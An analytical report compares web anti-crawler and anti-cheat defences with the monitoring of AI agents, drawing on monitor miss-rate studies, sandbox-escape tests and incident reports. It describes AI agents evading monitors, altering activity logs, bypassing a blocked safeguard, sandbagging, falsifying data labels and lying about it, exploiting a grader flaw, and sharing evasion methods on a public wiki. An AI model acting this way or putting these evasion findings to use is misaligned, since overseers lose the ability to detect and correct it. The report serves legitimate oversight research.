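In August 2025 Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of using "stealth, undeclared crawlers" to copy websites that had asked it not to. Cloudflare said it had set up new websites that forbade crawling, asked Perplexity about them and got answers based on their contents. Perplexity disputed the findings. Cloudflare had a commercial interest in the result because it sells protection against crawlers, but this kind of trap is a sound way to test the claim. Reddit sued Perplexity that October, accusing it of getting round copyright protections to scrape content, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Top Lawyer Bristles at Reddit, Amazon Litigation*.

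Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is about an agent that shops for its user. Amazon first asked Perplexity in November 2024 to stop deploying such agents, according to The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity's Comet agent*. In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Amazon wanted the Assistant to identify itself in its user-agent string, which would have let Amazon block it, but Perplexity chose not to do this. Amazon detected and blocked the Assistant at first, and the companies dispute whether Perplexity then deliberately altered the string.

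This is a problem for any scheme that relies on agents to identify themselves. If a shop blocks every agent that identifies itself, developers have a good reason to keep their agents from doing so.

In *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of refusing to "operate transparently". Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. On March 9, 2026, a district judge temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet agent from making purchases on Amazon (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots*, 2026). The appeals court put the order on hold the following week, before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

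On August 4 the Ninth Circuit appeals court threw out the order. The CFAA applies to someone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation, so the court had to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers. Judge Smith (2026) explains in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* that Comet runs on the user's own computer. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, but only the browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon's computers, with the Assistant as a tool.

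Amazon had argued that Perplexity's servers were directing the Assistant, which Perplexity had compared to "an efficient human shopper". Amazon also relied on a 2016 case in which the same court held Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook had told it to stop. Smith replied that the court in that case had assumed there was access without discussing it. This distinction is fairly narrow, since both companies kept using their users' accounts after being explicitly told to stop.

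The court was also cautious because the CFAA is mainly a criminal law. Courts resolve real doubts about the meaning of such laws against liability, and Amazon's interpretation might have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution. EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief supporting Perplexity's position, welcomed the ruling as legally and technically correct.

Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, writes that no statute now lets retailers bar this kind of traffic. That goes further than the ruling, which covers two statutes and one product. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) lists claims that remain open, including interference with property or contracts and breaking technical locks on copyrighted work. It also advises AI companies to avoid direct connections between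 their own servers and the websites their agents visit. A court could therefore rule differently on an agent whose browser runs in its developer's data centre.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August decision, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on September 10. The ruling had sent the case back to the district court and settled only whether Amazon could have a temporary order, so Amazon could still win with new evidence about how much control Perplexity has over the Assistant.

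Smith also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. But to enforce a ban on agents, Amazon would first have to detect which customers were using agents, then decide whether to close the accounts of people who were trying to buy something.

### How long these defences have lasted

| Defence | Start | Known limit or failure | How long it has held |
|---|---|---|---|
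| Withheld positions in Valorant | 2020 | Wallhacks can show opponents just before they appear | About 6 years |
| Secure Boot and TPM requirements in Call of Duty and Battlefield 6 | 2025 | They do not stop cheats on a second computer | About a year, too short to judge |
| Anubis | January 2025 | Some crawlers had learned to solve it by August 2025 | About 7 months against those crawlers |
| Web Bot Auth | Still a draft | Operators can choose not to sign | Too early to judge |
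| Amazon's court order against Perplexity | March 9, 2026 | The appeals court paused it within about a week | It never took effect |

Fog of War has lasted because a cheater can get the positions it withholds only by finding a fault in Riot's server. Better hardware or a better disguise does not help. A crawler's operator, by contrast, can get past Anubis with a little programming and some computing time, both of which are cheap.

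Anubis also shows how a slow repair weakens a defence. It worked for about 7 months, and the new kind of problem was ready about 13 months after Codeberg's report. If every crawler had learned to solve the old kind in August 2025, Anubis would have been ineffective for about 65% of those 20 months. It did better in practice because many crawlers had not learned to solve it.

Web Bot Auth's signatures may well stay hard to forge for many years, since forging one would mean breaking the cryptography or stealing a key. But an evader doesn't need to forge one while websites still admit visitors without signatures. A website that required signatures would turn away nearly all of its human readers, because their browsers don't sign requests.

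## What has been measured about monitors of AI agents

In March 2026 OpenAI published figures from a language model that monitors the coding agents its staff use. The monitor checked tens of millions of sessions over five months. About 1,000 of them triggered moderate-severity alerts, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, many because OpenAI's testers had deliberately provoked the agent. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare cases such as an agent following a coherent hidden plan.

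### Monitors at work inside AI companies

The monitor raised fewer than one alert per 10,000 sessions, so people could read every alert. But these figures are not enough to calculate a miss rate. OpenAI's main evidence about misses was that the monitor had flagged every session that employees reported separately. A report from the GovAI Winter Fellowship, a research programme on AI governance, argues that this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

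The report also notes that Anthropic publishes how often its monitor flags transcripts of harmful behaviour that Anthropic constructed, but not how often later filters discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it. Such filters can lose many real cases, as the second stage of Claude Code's auto mode did.

The fellowship report recommends that companies publish how much of their agents' work the monitors cover, how many artificial attacks reach a human reviewer, how many of those the reviewer escalates, and how long detection takes. OpenAI had reported its coverage, which was 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. At that rate, about 10,000 of every ten million sessions go unread, far more than the number that set off alerts.

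By September OpenAI was monitoring all tool use by its new model, GPT-6 Astra, both inside the company and among customers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a pre-release trial. Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each redid the last step of 54,218 past tasks from OpenAI staff, using simulated tools, and the monitor rated the results. It flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times.

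Astra may have misbehaved half as often, or the monitor may have detected a smaller share of its misbehaviour. Ban counts in games are ambiguous in the same way. OpenAI judged misbehaviour in this trial from the chain of thought, and the same document reports that Astra's contains less incriminating information than Sol's. At least part of the improvement is probably real, because Astra also did better in tests of agents' actions in simulated workplaces. Without extra instructions about when to ask for approval, Astra caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for Sol.

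In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 old transcripts. In August, while collecting records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, its staff found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed.

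Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

This is reassuring about very common failures, but four incidents are too few to estimate a miss rate. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The fourth incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The first search failed because it never reached the right transcripts, which is the coverage problem that monika_j and Hobbhahn describe.

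### Reading the reasoning as well as the actions

Researchers can measure a monitor's miss rate directly if they set up the task so that they know what the agent did. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 OpenAI study, Guan, Wang and colleagues used three kinds of test. In the first, they changed the agent's instructions, for example by adding a hint, and asked the monitor whether the change had influenced the answer. In the second, they set problems with only a few possible solutions, such as mathematics that requires a particular theorem, and asked the monitor which steps the agent had taken. The third kind included coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, so any agent that passed must have cheated.

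Each monitor's score was the share of real cases it caught multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly left alone. A website's detector that catches 70% of bots and wrongly flags 1% of people would score 0.7 × 0.99, or about 0.69. Guessing at random scores 0.25 and flagging everything scores zero.

The score does not depend on the base rate, so it allows a fair comparison between a model that cheats often and one that rarely does. It is less useful for deciding whether a monitor is good enough to use. A monitor with a 1% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate would get a high score of 0.98 but could still raise more false alarms than its reviewers can handle.

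Monitors given only the agent's actions and final answers did moderately well. Monitors given only the chain of thought did much better, and those given everything did best overall. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, so Guan and colleagues suggest that a developer could replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model could be about as capable and easier to monitor, but would cost more to run.

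Two cheaper changes also helped. A weak monitor did better when it could reason for longer, especially if it could read the agent's reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the agent's reasoning about them improved results in many of the tests.

Many of these tests measured whether a monitor could detect harmless properties, such as which theorem an agent had used, because well-behaved models may provide too few examples of misbehaviour. Scores on these tests were somewhat correlated with scores on tests for misbehaviour in the models studied. But an agent has no reason to hide which theorem it used, so a monitor that can identify the theorem may still be unable to detect sabotage.

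In January 2026 METR published a small test in which each agent received an ordinary task and a side task that it was supposed to complete without alerting the monitor. METR told the monitor only about the ordinary task. It varied both the agent and the monitor, and set each monitor's threshold to flag 5% of benign runs.

In METR's tests, monitors caught more when they were more capable and missed more when the agents were more capable. METR measured capability by time horizon, which is how long a human would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. When monitors could not read the agent's reasoning, the agent's chance of success depended partly on how its time horizon compared with the monitor's. A company that monitors its newest agent with an old, cheap model should therefore expect to miss more.

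Monitors caught GPT-5 much more often when they could read its reasoning. On runs in which it completed the side task, they caught it 80% of the time with access to its reasoning and 52% of the time without. METR's summary gives a gain of more than 50 percentage points, which does not match these rates. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, possibly because the monitors received only a summary of its reasoning, or because they usually caught it even without it.

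METR used only six main tasks and nine side tasks. It had not trained the agents to hide what they were doing, and most acted very suspiciously. The 5% false alarm rate was far higher than a company could accept across millions of sessions, and a stricter limit would have raised the miss rates.

The monitors often detected that an agent had done something extra but did not rate it suspicious enough to flag. Claude Code's auto mode had a similar weakness. Giving a monitor more evidence will not fix this kind of mistake unless its judgment also improves.

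### Harder problems with less written reasoning

In 2025 Guan and colleagues found that further training by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, had not made models much harder to monitor. They saw no particular reason to worry about the trends they had measured. In May 2026 Taylor, a researcher at AISI, gave his personal view that AIs which deliberately do bad things "can usually be caught". The accompanying report, *Loss of Oversight*, which he wrote with Heitmann and others at AISI, draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how this might change.

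Astra's release that September changed the situation. AISI published results for several more models on December 2. The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (凤凰网, 2026) describes those results in detail.

| What the researchers measured | Earlier models | Recent models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest maths problems solved without written working, by the time a strong student would need | At most about 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) | 凤凰网 |
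| Share of reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens (word fragments) that obeyed an instruction about how to write them | 1.7% (GPT-5.5), 16.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 60.9% (GPT-6 Astra) | OpenAI |
| Share of actual attempts that left the weakest simulated sandbox without an alert | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2), 32% (a model code-named DERWENT) | 凤凰网 |

The first row matters because if an agent can plan something harmful without writing its reasoning down, a monitor that reads both reasoning and actions can check only the actions. The 40 minutes is an estimate of how hard the problems were, and the model took less time than that.

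*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* checks this on a wider set of tasks. It puts Astra's time horizon without written reasoning between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly every task in the set. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If their new estimate is right, Astra passed 7 minutes more than a year early and may already have passed 30.

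The second row shows how well a model controls its own reasoning text when given harmless instructions, such as writing only in lowercase letters. The test does not measure whether a model would use this control to mislead a monitor. It works as an early warning, because a model that cannot follow such an instruction probably cannot keep evidence out of its reasoning either. AISI found a similar improvement when it told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning, although they still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words.

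OpenAI also repeated the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability* on Astra. Monitors did worse on Astra than on Sol, whether they read only the reasoning or saw everything. Most of the drop in the reasoning-only scores came from Astra writing less reasoning, sometimes none. In several tests, the gap largely closed when the researchers compared longer reasoning of equal length from the two models. In two others, it remained because Astra gave a plausible explanation that left out what had influenced it.

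Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. This was partly a real improvement, because Astra's answers more often mentioned the information that had influenced them. But in one test Astra scored better only because it was worse than Sol at hiding confidential figures it had leaked, and a later model could easily hide them better.

OpenAI does not know why Astra controls its reasoning so well. The company is fairly confident that it did not train the model directly on the content of its reasoning. But Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models.

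OpenAI argued for releasing Astra anyway on the grounds that it misbehaves less. Less misbehavior can make up for a weaker monitor, but only up to a point. If an agent attempts something harmful 100 times and the monitor misses 20% of the attempts, 20 get through. If the next model makes 50 attempts and the monitor misses 40%, 20 still get through.

In September the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thought it was too early to tell whether Astra was the start of a trend, according to The Stack. The December results make a trend more likely. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions, and Taylor and colleagues report that several properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. Although DERWENT, the newest model AISI tested, scored lower than Claude Mythos 5.2 in the sandbox, it still scored well above the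 earlier models.

### Tests in which the agent tries to evade

AISI told the models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor examined their actions but not their reasoning. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off refused in 64% of its runs. When it did try to escape the weakest sandbox, it got out without an alert in 45% of attempts.

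Leaving out refusals makes sense in a test of the monitor, because a refusal gives it nothing to detect. But a measure of how often the model escaped when told to should include them. If the 64% applies equally to the weakest sandbox, about 16% of all runs there ended in an undetected escape. This figure cannot be compared with the earlier models' 15%, which excludes refusals.

The 45% measures how often an agent both escaped the sandbox and avoided an alert, so it is not a miss rate either. A model that was better at escaping would score higher even if the monitor caught the same share of escapes. The rise from under 15% therefore combines greater skill at escaping with greater skill at going unnoticed. Both make an undetected escape more likely, but only the second is a problem with monitoring.

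The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. An agent that has to do more leaves more evidence, so a stronger sandbox also makes escapes easier to detect. iFeng (凤凰网) reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign of the trend reversing by itself.

OpenAI also compared different kinds of monitor. It gave Astra coding tasks based on its employees' real work, along with a harmful side task and an instruction to hide it. Astra was much better than Sol at getting past a monitor that read only the reasoning. A monitor that saw everything missed almost nothing, but OpenAI had set it to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms.

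OpenAI cannot run its everyday system that way, because somebody has to deal with the alerts. The everyday system gives each alert a priority, and only the highest priority pages the security team. Astra sometimes avoided triggering a highest-priority alert. Its success rate therefore depends on whether a lower-priority alert counts as catching it, since nobody may read that alert in time to stop it. This is a version of the GovAI report's objection.

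OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside ordinary, unrelated text. If a harmful task was hard enough to require written reasoning, that reasoning still contained evidence a monitor could find. This is the main reason to track how much models can do without writing anything down, because as that increases, they can do more harmful tasks without leaving such evidence.

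AISI found in November that a monitor's measured miss rate depends heavily on how well the test attacks were prepared (Faisal, 2026, *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*).

Agents increasingly recognise that they are being tested. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about how the model would otherwise behave. Transformer points out that the true awareness rate may be higher because Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models did.

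The same problem affects tests of monitors. In one of OpenAI's tests, just telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning sometimes led it to write much less. If the agent in a test did not know about the monitor, the measured miss rate could therefore be too low for agents that do know. By now most agents could reasonably assume that something is monitoring them.

### Agents that tried to weaken their own oversight

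Most of OpenAI's evidence in September came from tests in which it had told Astra to evade monitoring. But in some cases Astra tried to evade simply because it knew a monitor was present, which Sol did not do.

Astra also bypassed safeguards in ordinary work. In the trial on past tasks, it changed one that was blocking an emergency software release a user had requested. OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding to eagerness to finish the task and a tendency to treat anything as allowed unless the user has clearly forbidden it. Astra seems more careful than Sol when a refusal is explicit. In a test where an automatic reviewer had just blocked an action, Sol tried to bypass the decision in 5% of runs and Astra in none.

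凤凰网 also mentions OpenAI agents that tried to alter records of their own activity and to weaken monitoring. Their reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning records, so a monitor that read the reasoning still had good evidence. But if an agent switched a monitor off, its later actions would be missing from the company's figures, and the low number of alerts would look like good behaviour.

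Deliberately poor work is harder to detect because it can look the same as an honest failure. OpenAI warns that it would be hard to tell the two apart with a monitor that has access only to actions. Astra could underperform on instruction without triggering even monitors designed to detect underperformance.

Two outside organizations, AISI and Apollo, tested Astra for sabotage or dishonesty that nobody had asked for. AISI found no case in which Astra sabotaged AI safety research, and very few in which it refused to help. In Apollo's simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. It falsified none in another 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. When answering some follow-up questions, though, Astra repeated its false claims to a human.

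These results are encouraging, but both tests were simulations, and an agent may behave differently in real work. False labels are also easier to count than mediocre research, because a tester can know the right labels in advance.

### Monitors that read internal activity

Because written reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence, developers are also trying to monitor activations, which a model produces whether or not it writes anything down. OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating and says it will not let monitoring get worse beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned. It did not give the limit in the system card.

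Researchers could measure monitors that read activations with the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, which Guan and colleagues designed to work with any kind of evidence. They compared only monitors that read reasoning, actions or both. OpenAI says it is uncertain whether activation monitoring and its other efforts will let it stay confident in monitoring as models become more capable.

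## Which features of the web contests carry over to AI agents

The web contests are a guide to monitoring AI agents only where the two situations share the features that decided who won. One difference is that an AI developer can record its agent's written reasoning and the activations behind it, while a game company cannot read a cheater's thoughts.

### Control of the machine

Anti-cheat software runs on the suspect's computer, whereas an AI agent often runs on its developer's servers. The developer also holds the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), keeps the logs and chooses the agent's tools. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists some ways a developer can use this control, such as blocking a suspicious output, undoing its effects or making the model try again. The privilege argument that Storey and colleagues made for ad blockers implies that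 the developer should have a large and lasting advantage.

Malware analysts have had much the same advantage for decades without winning the arms race. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) describes how they run a suspicious program in a sandbox on a machine they control. Modern malware often checks for signs of the sandbox first (a "red pill") and behaves harmlessly if it finds any. Analysts hide those signs (a "blue pill"), and malware authors look for others. An AI agent may have even more clues that it is being tested, because it can read its instructions and files and judge whether its actions would have real consequences.

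The comparison with malware is weaker after an agent is released. An analyst cannot follow malware from the sandbox to a victim's computer, but a developer can keep monitoring an agent that runs on the developer's own servers. An agent that behaves well whenever it might be monitored will then always behave well, but only if the monitors cover everything and the agent cannot tell when they are off. Aonzo and colleagues recommend making tests look like real use by giving the agent realistic systems and holding back any irreversible action. They also suggest repeating the tests at unpredictable times after release.

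The developer gives up some control when an agent works on a customer's computer. If the model still runs on the developer's servers, the developer can read every command it issues, but the customer controls the machine that runs them and any records kept there. If customers can download the weights, they can run the agent without a monitor.

A developer can also own the machine an agent runs on without understanding what is on it. An ad blocker had complete power over a page but still had to work out which parts were ads. Today's agents store their memories as text, which a monitor can read. Taylor, summarising *Loss of Oversight*, warns that future systems might store memories in less readable formats or keep changing their weights between sessions. The developer might then be unable to interpret those memories or weights.

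### Monitors built from the same models

A CAPTCHA needs a task that people can do and programs cannot, so better programs could only weaken it. A monitor for AI agents doesn't need such a gap. AISI describes it as typical for one frontier agent to monitor another, and in METR's tests, more capable monitors caught more. A developer can therefore offset at least some of the agents' progress by upgrading the monitor.

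The monitor may share the agent's faults, though. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models make the same mistake. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of a set of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The same formula applies to an agent and a monitor that each judge whether an action is allowed. Suppose the agent wrongly accepts 5% of forbidden actions and the monitor wrongly accepts 10%. The table shows how many of the agent's mistakes the monitor would catch.

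| Correlation between their errors | Forbidden actions that both accept | Share of the agent's mistakes that the monitor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.56 | 4.2% | 17% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5% | 0% |

The monitor correctly classifies 90% of forbidden actions in every row. A developer who tested it on a random sample of forbidden actions would get the same score for every row, and would not learn whether it catches most of this agent's mistakes or almost none.

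The two middle correlations come from experiments. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge the same claims. With one way of reading the models' activations, the average correlation was 0.26 between models from different families and 0.36 within a family. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

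Neither experiment involved an agent at work, so the correlations could differ for real monitors. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output than when both judge the same fixed claims. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

Evidence is mixed on whether buying the monitor from another company makes it less likely to share the agent's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantially higher correlation between models from the same developer. But Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as three models from Google. Even where Gorbett and colleagues found a lower correlation across families, the share of false claims that both models accepted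 barely changed, falling from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method and rising from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

A weaker model may make a better second monitor than a strong one. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. If a company's first monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and it adds a second strong monitor with the same miss rate and a correlation of 0.56, both would miss 6.0% of harmful actions. If it instead adds a weak monitor that misses 35%, with a correlation of 0.07, both would miss 4.5%. But a monitor that makes so many mistakes would probably also raise many false alarms, which the company would have to handle.

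Monitors that read activations do not automatically solve the problem either. Reading activations instead of answers cut the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1% in experiments by Gorbett and colleagues. The improvement came entirely from greater accuracy, because the errors were at least as correlated as before.

A developer can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers by asking both models about a claim and its opposite. If both models accept the claim and its opposite, they share at least one error. The check cannot find cases where both models consistently choose the wrong side, because these look the same as cases where both are right.

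One shared fault, a model's leniency toward its own work, is fairly easy to avoid by having the model judge that work in a separate conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models and found that they often rated an action as safer when it appeared in the conversation as their own earlier work. In one test, this made a model five times more likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction planted in the files. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Allowing more reasoning did not consistently help. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect on its ratings.

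The bias was strongest when models judged actions they had just generated. A developer that tests a monitor on a fixed set of examples could therefore overestimate how well the monitor will check its own actions.

Shared judgment is less of a handicap when an agent recognises that it is breaking a rule, because a monitor built from the same model should be able to recognise the violation too. The monitor might still choose not to report it. Khullar and colleagues discuss earlier work on this kind of collusion, but do not think collusion explains the bias they found.

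### Training as feedback

A banned cheater learns something from the ban and can tell other cheaters. An AI agent normally forgets a blocked action when the session ends, which puts it at a disadvantage compared with cheat developers. But what it learned can persist through training, stored memories, published text or other agents.

If a monitor's verdict counts towards a model's score in reinforcement learning, the model receives feedback on every attempt. Riot delays bans to deny cheaters this kind of information, but a developer could give it to an agent thousands of times without meaning to help it evade the monitor.

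*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Baker and colleagues penalised models during training when a monitor found evidence of cheating in their written reasoning. A model can avoid this penalty either by not cheating or by not writing about it, and training rewards both equally. Some models learned to cheat without revealing it. The monitor's alerts can therefore fall to almost nothing while the cheating continues.

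Leaving the reasoning out of the score reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. The same review of earlier work cites a finding that training only on a model's outputs can also teach it to obscure its reasoning, and that this behavior can spread to other tasks. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that two methods that don't require training against a monitor, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models, can each increase a model's control over its reasoning.

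A developer can decide which monitors influence training, whereas a game company cannot stop cheaters from learning from bans. Taylor recommends keeping the most informative and fragile evidence out of training and using it as an independent check. Riot can do something similar by using a trap to count cheaters without banning them. This check would weaken if developers kept changing the training until the independent monitor stopped raising alerts, because they could select a model that evades the monitor.

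Agents can also learn about monitors from published text, though more slowly. Developers train models on web text, which includes papers about how monitors work and where they fail. Filter lists have a similar problem, since publishers can read the rules that volunteers write. It is unclear how much agents have learned about monitors this way.

### The agents that used a public wiki

In September 2026, researchers Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd gave Reuters evidence that AI agents had been trading methods much as cheaters do. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that the agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German site for programmers, where they shared ways to cheat on tasks, bypass OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. When a moderator began deleting pages in June,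 one agent told the others where to find a backup.

According to the researchers' account in Clark's *Import AI 472*, the agents were supposed to have only read access to the web, but they found a way to use it to write. OpenAI controlled the agents' machines but not the wiki, and its restriction failed where the two connected.

About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, and much of the activity came from Microsoft servers of a kind OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI confirmed the link after the story appeared. In its statement, reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company referred to an incident "where our agents wrote to several internet sites".

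Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the agents used the wiki for roughly two months. The researchers believe that activity plummeted a day after OpenAI found out. If they are right, OpenAI took nearly all of those two months to notice the problem and then responded quickly. Its control of the agents let it respond much faster than most web defenders can, but only once it knew about the problem.

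The agents were also poor at hiding. They wrote in ordinary language on public pages, and an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, had his own AI agent search for their odd names and repeated phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Much of this is unconfirmed, and the volunteers mostly could not tell who had run the agents. A group of agents using a private code would be much harder to find.

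It is not known whether any of the shared knowledge outlasted those agents. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes them as models in training. If their task scores fed back into that training, copying answers from the wiki would have raised those scores, and later versions might have become more likely to look for message boards. This is speculation, which the posts alone cannot confirm or rule out.

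Developers can learn from each other's failures too, but only if they hear about them. Reuters' sources said OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks before the story appeared. During that time, other companies had no reason to check whether their own agents were doing the same. Ad-block volunteers, by contrast, publish each new trick as soon as they have a rule for it.

Agents can spread a method much faster than human cheaters can. Clark describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents shared a library of solutions to 71 mathematics problems. They had solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, the method for exploiting it had spread through the library and the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. Cheat developers took weeks or months to get round Valve's and Riot's defences, but that time included working out the method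 as well as sharing it.

### Motive

People who buy cheats want to get past the anti-cheat software. Most agents show no such aim, and the DeepMind experiment gives some idea of how they respond to a chance to cheat. Sixty-two of the 100 agents never learned of the flaw. Of the other 38, 14 used it and 24 refused and objected, some by filing bug reports or protesting on the group's message board. Five of the 14 hesitated but gave in when they saw cheating agents beating them.

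Web defenders have never had so many potential evaders willing to report the others. But the agents' objections had no effect, because nobody read the reports as they came in and the agents could not remove a false solution. More than a third of the agents that knew about the flaw also exploited it, despite an explicit instruction not to cheat.

A developer can respond by retraining the model, which changes every copy the developer runs. Riot has no equivalent, because it can ban cheaters but can't make them honest. Retraining does not always work, though. Aonzo and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers trained models to misbehave when the prompt contained a certain trigger, such as a particular year. The behaviour stayed hidden in ordinary tests and survived standard safety training.

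Successful retraining also makes each alert less likely to be real. In the earlier example, the monitor had a 0.01% false alarm rate over 10 million sessions. If retraining cut the number of harmful sessions from 100 to 10, the share of alerts that were real would fall from 8.7% to less than 1%. Reviewers who almost never see a real case may stop looking carefully.

A fault can also be harder to detect when there is no motive behind it. Taylor is confident about catching deliberate misbehaviour, but not about catching faults that a model is unaware of, which are usually much harder to find. An agent that sincerely believes an action is allowed has no incriminating plan to write down. Aonzo and colleagues do not require intent for evasion. They count any pattern of behaviour that makes a test unrepresentative, whatever caused it.

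Some people who use agents intend to evade detection. A customer who wants an agent's help with a crime can open new accounts, vary a request and share what works, just as a game cheater does. A developer can retrain an agent but not a customer, so evidence from the web contests applies more directly to this kind of misuse than to an agent acting on its own.

### One harmful act or several

Game companies and publishers can tolerate some steady evasion, so a detector with a 10% miss rate can work well for them. For an AI agent, the same rate could be reassuring or alarming, depending on how many acts the harm requires.

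If an agent needs only one act to succeed, a monitor with a 10% miss rate lets it through 10% of the time. If the agent needs three acts and the monitor can stop it at any of them, the agent succeeds only if the monitor misses all three. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, if the misses are independent.

Misses may not be independent. For example, the monitor might wrongly treat a whole task as approved by the user and so make the same mistake at every step. The table uses a 10% miss rate throughout and varies only the cause of the misses.

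| Cause of the misses | One act escapes | Three acts in a row escape |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, separately for each act | 10% | 0.1% |
| A blind spot covering 5% of tasks, and chance in the rest | 10% | About 5% |
| A blind spot covering 10% of tasks | 10% | 10% |

In the second row, half of the misses come from the blind spot, which makes three escapes in a row 50 times as likely. An agent could also make later misses more likely by using the first unnoticed act to weaken the monitor, or by repeating whatever worked. But if the first act raises some suspicion without triggering an alert, a monitor that remembers it may judge the next act more strictly.

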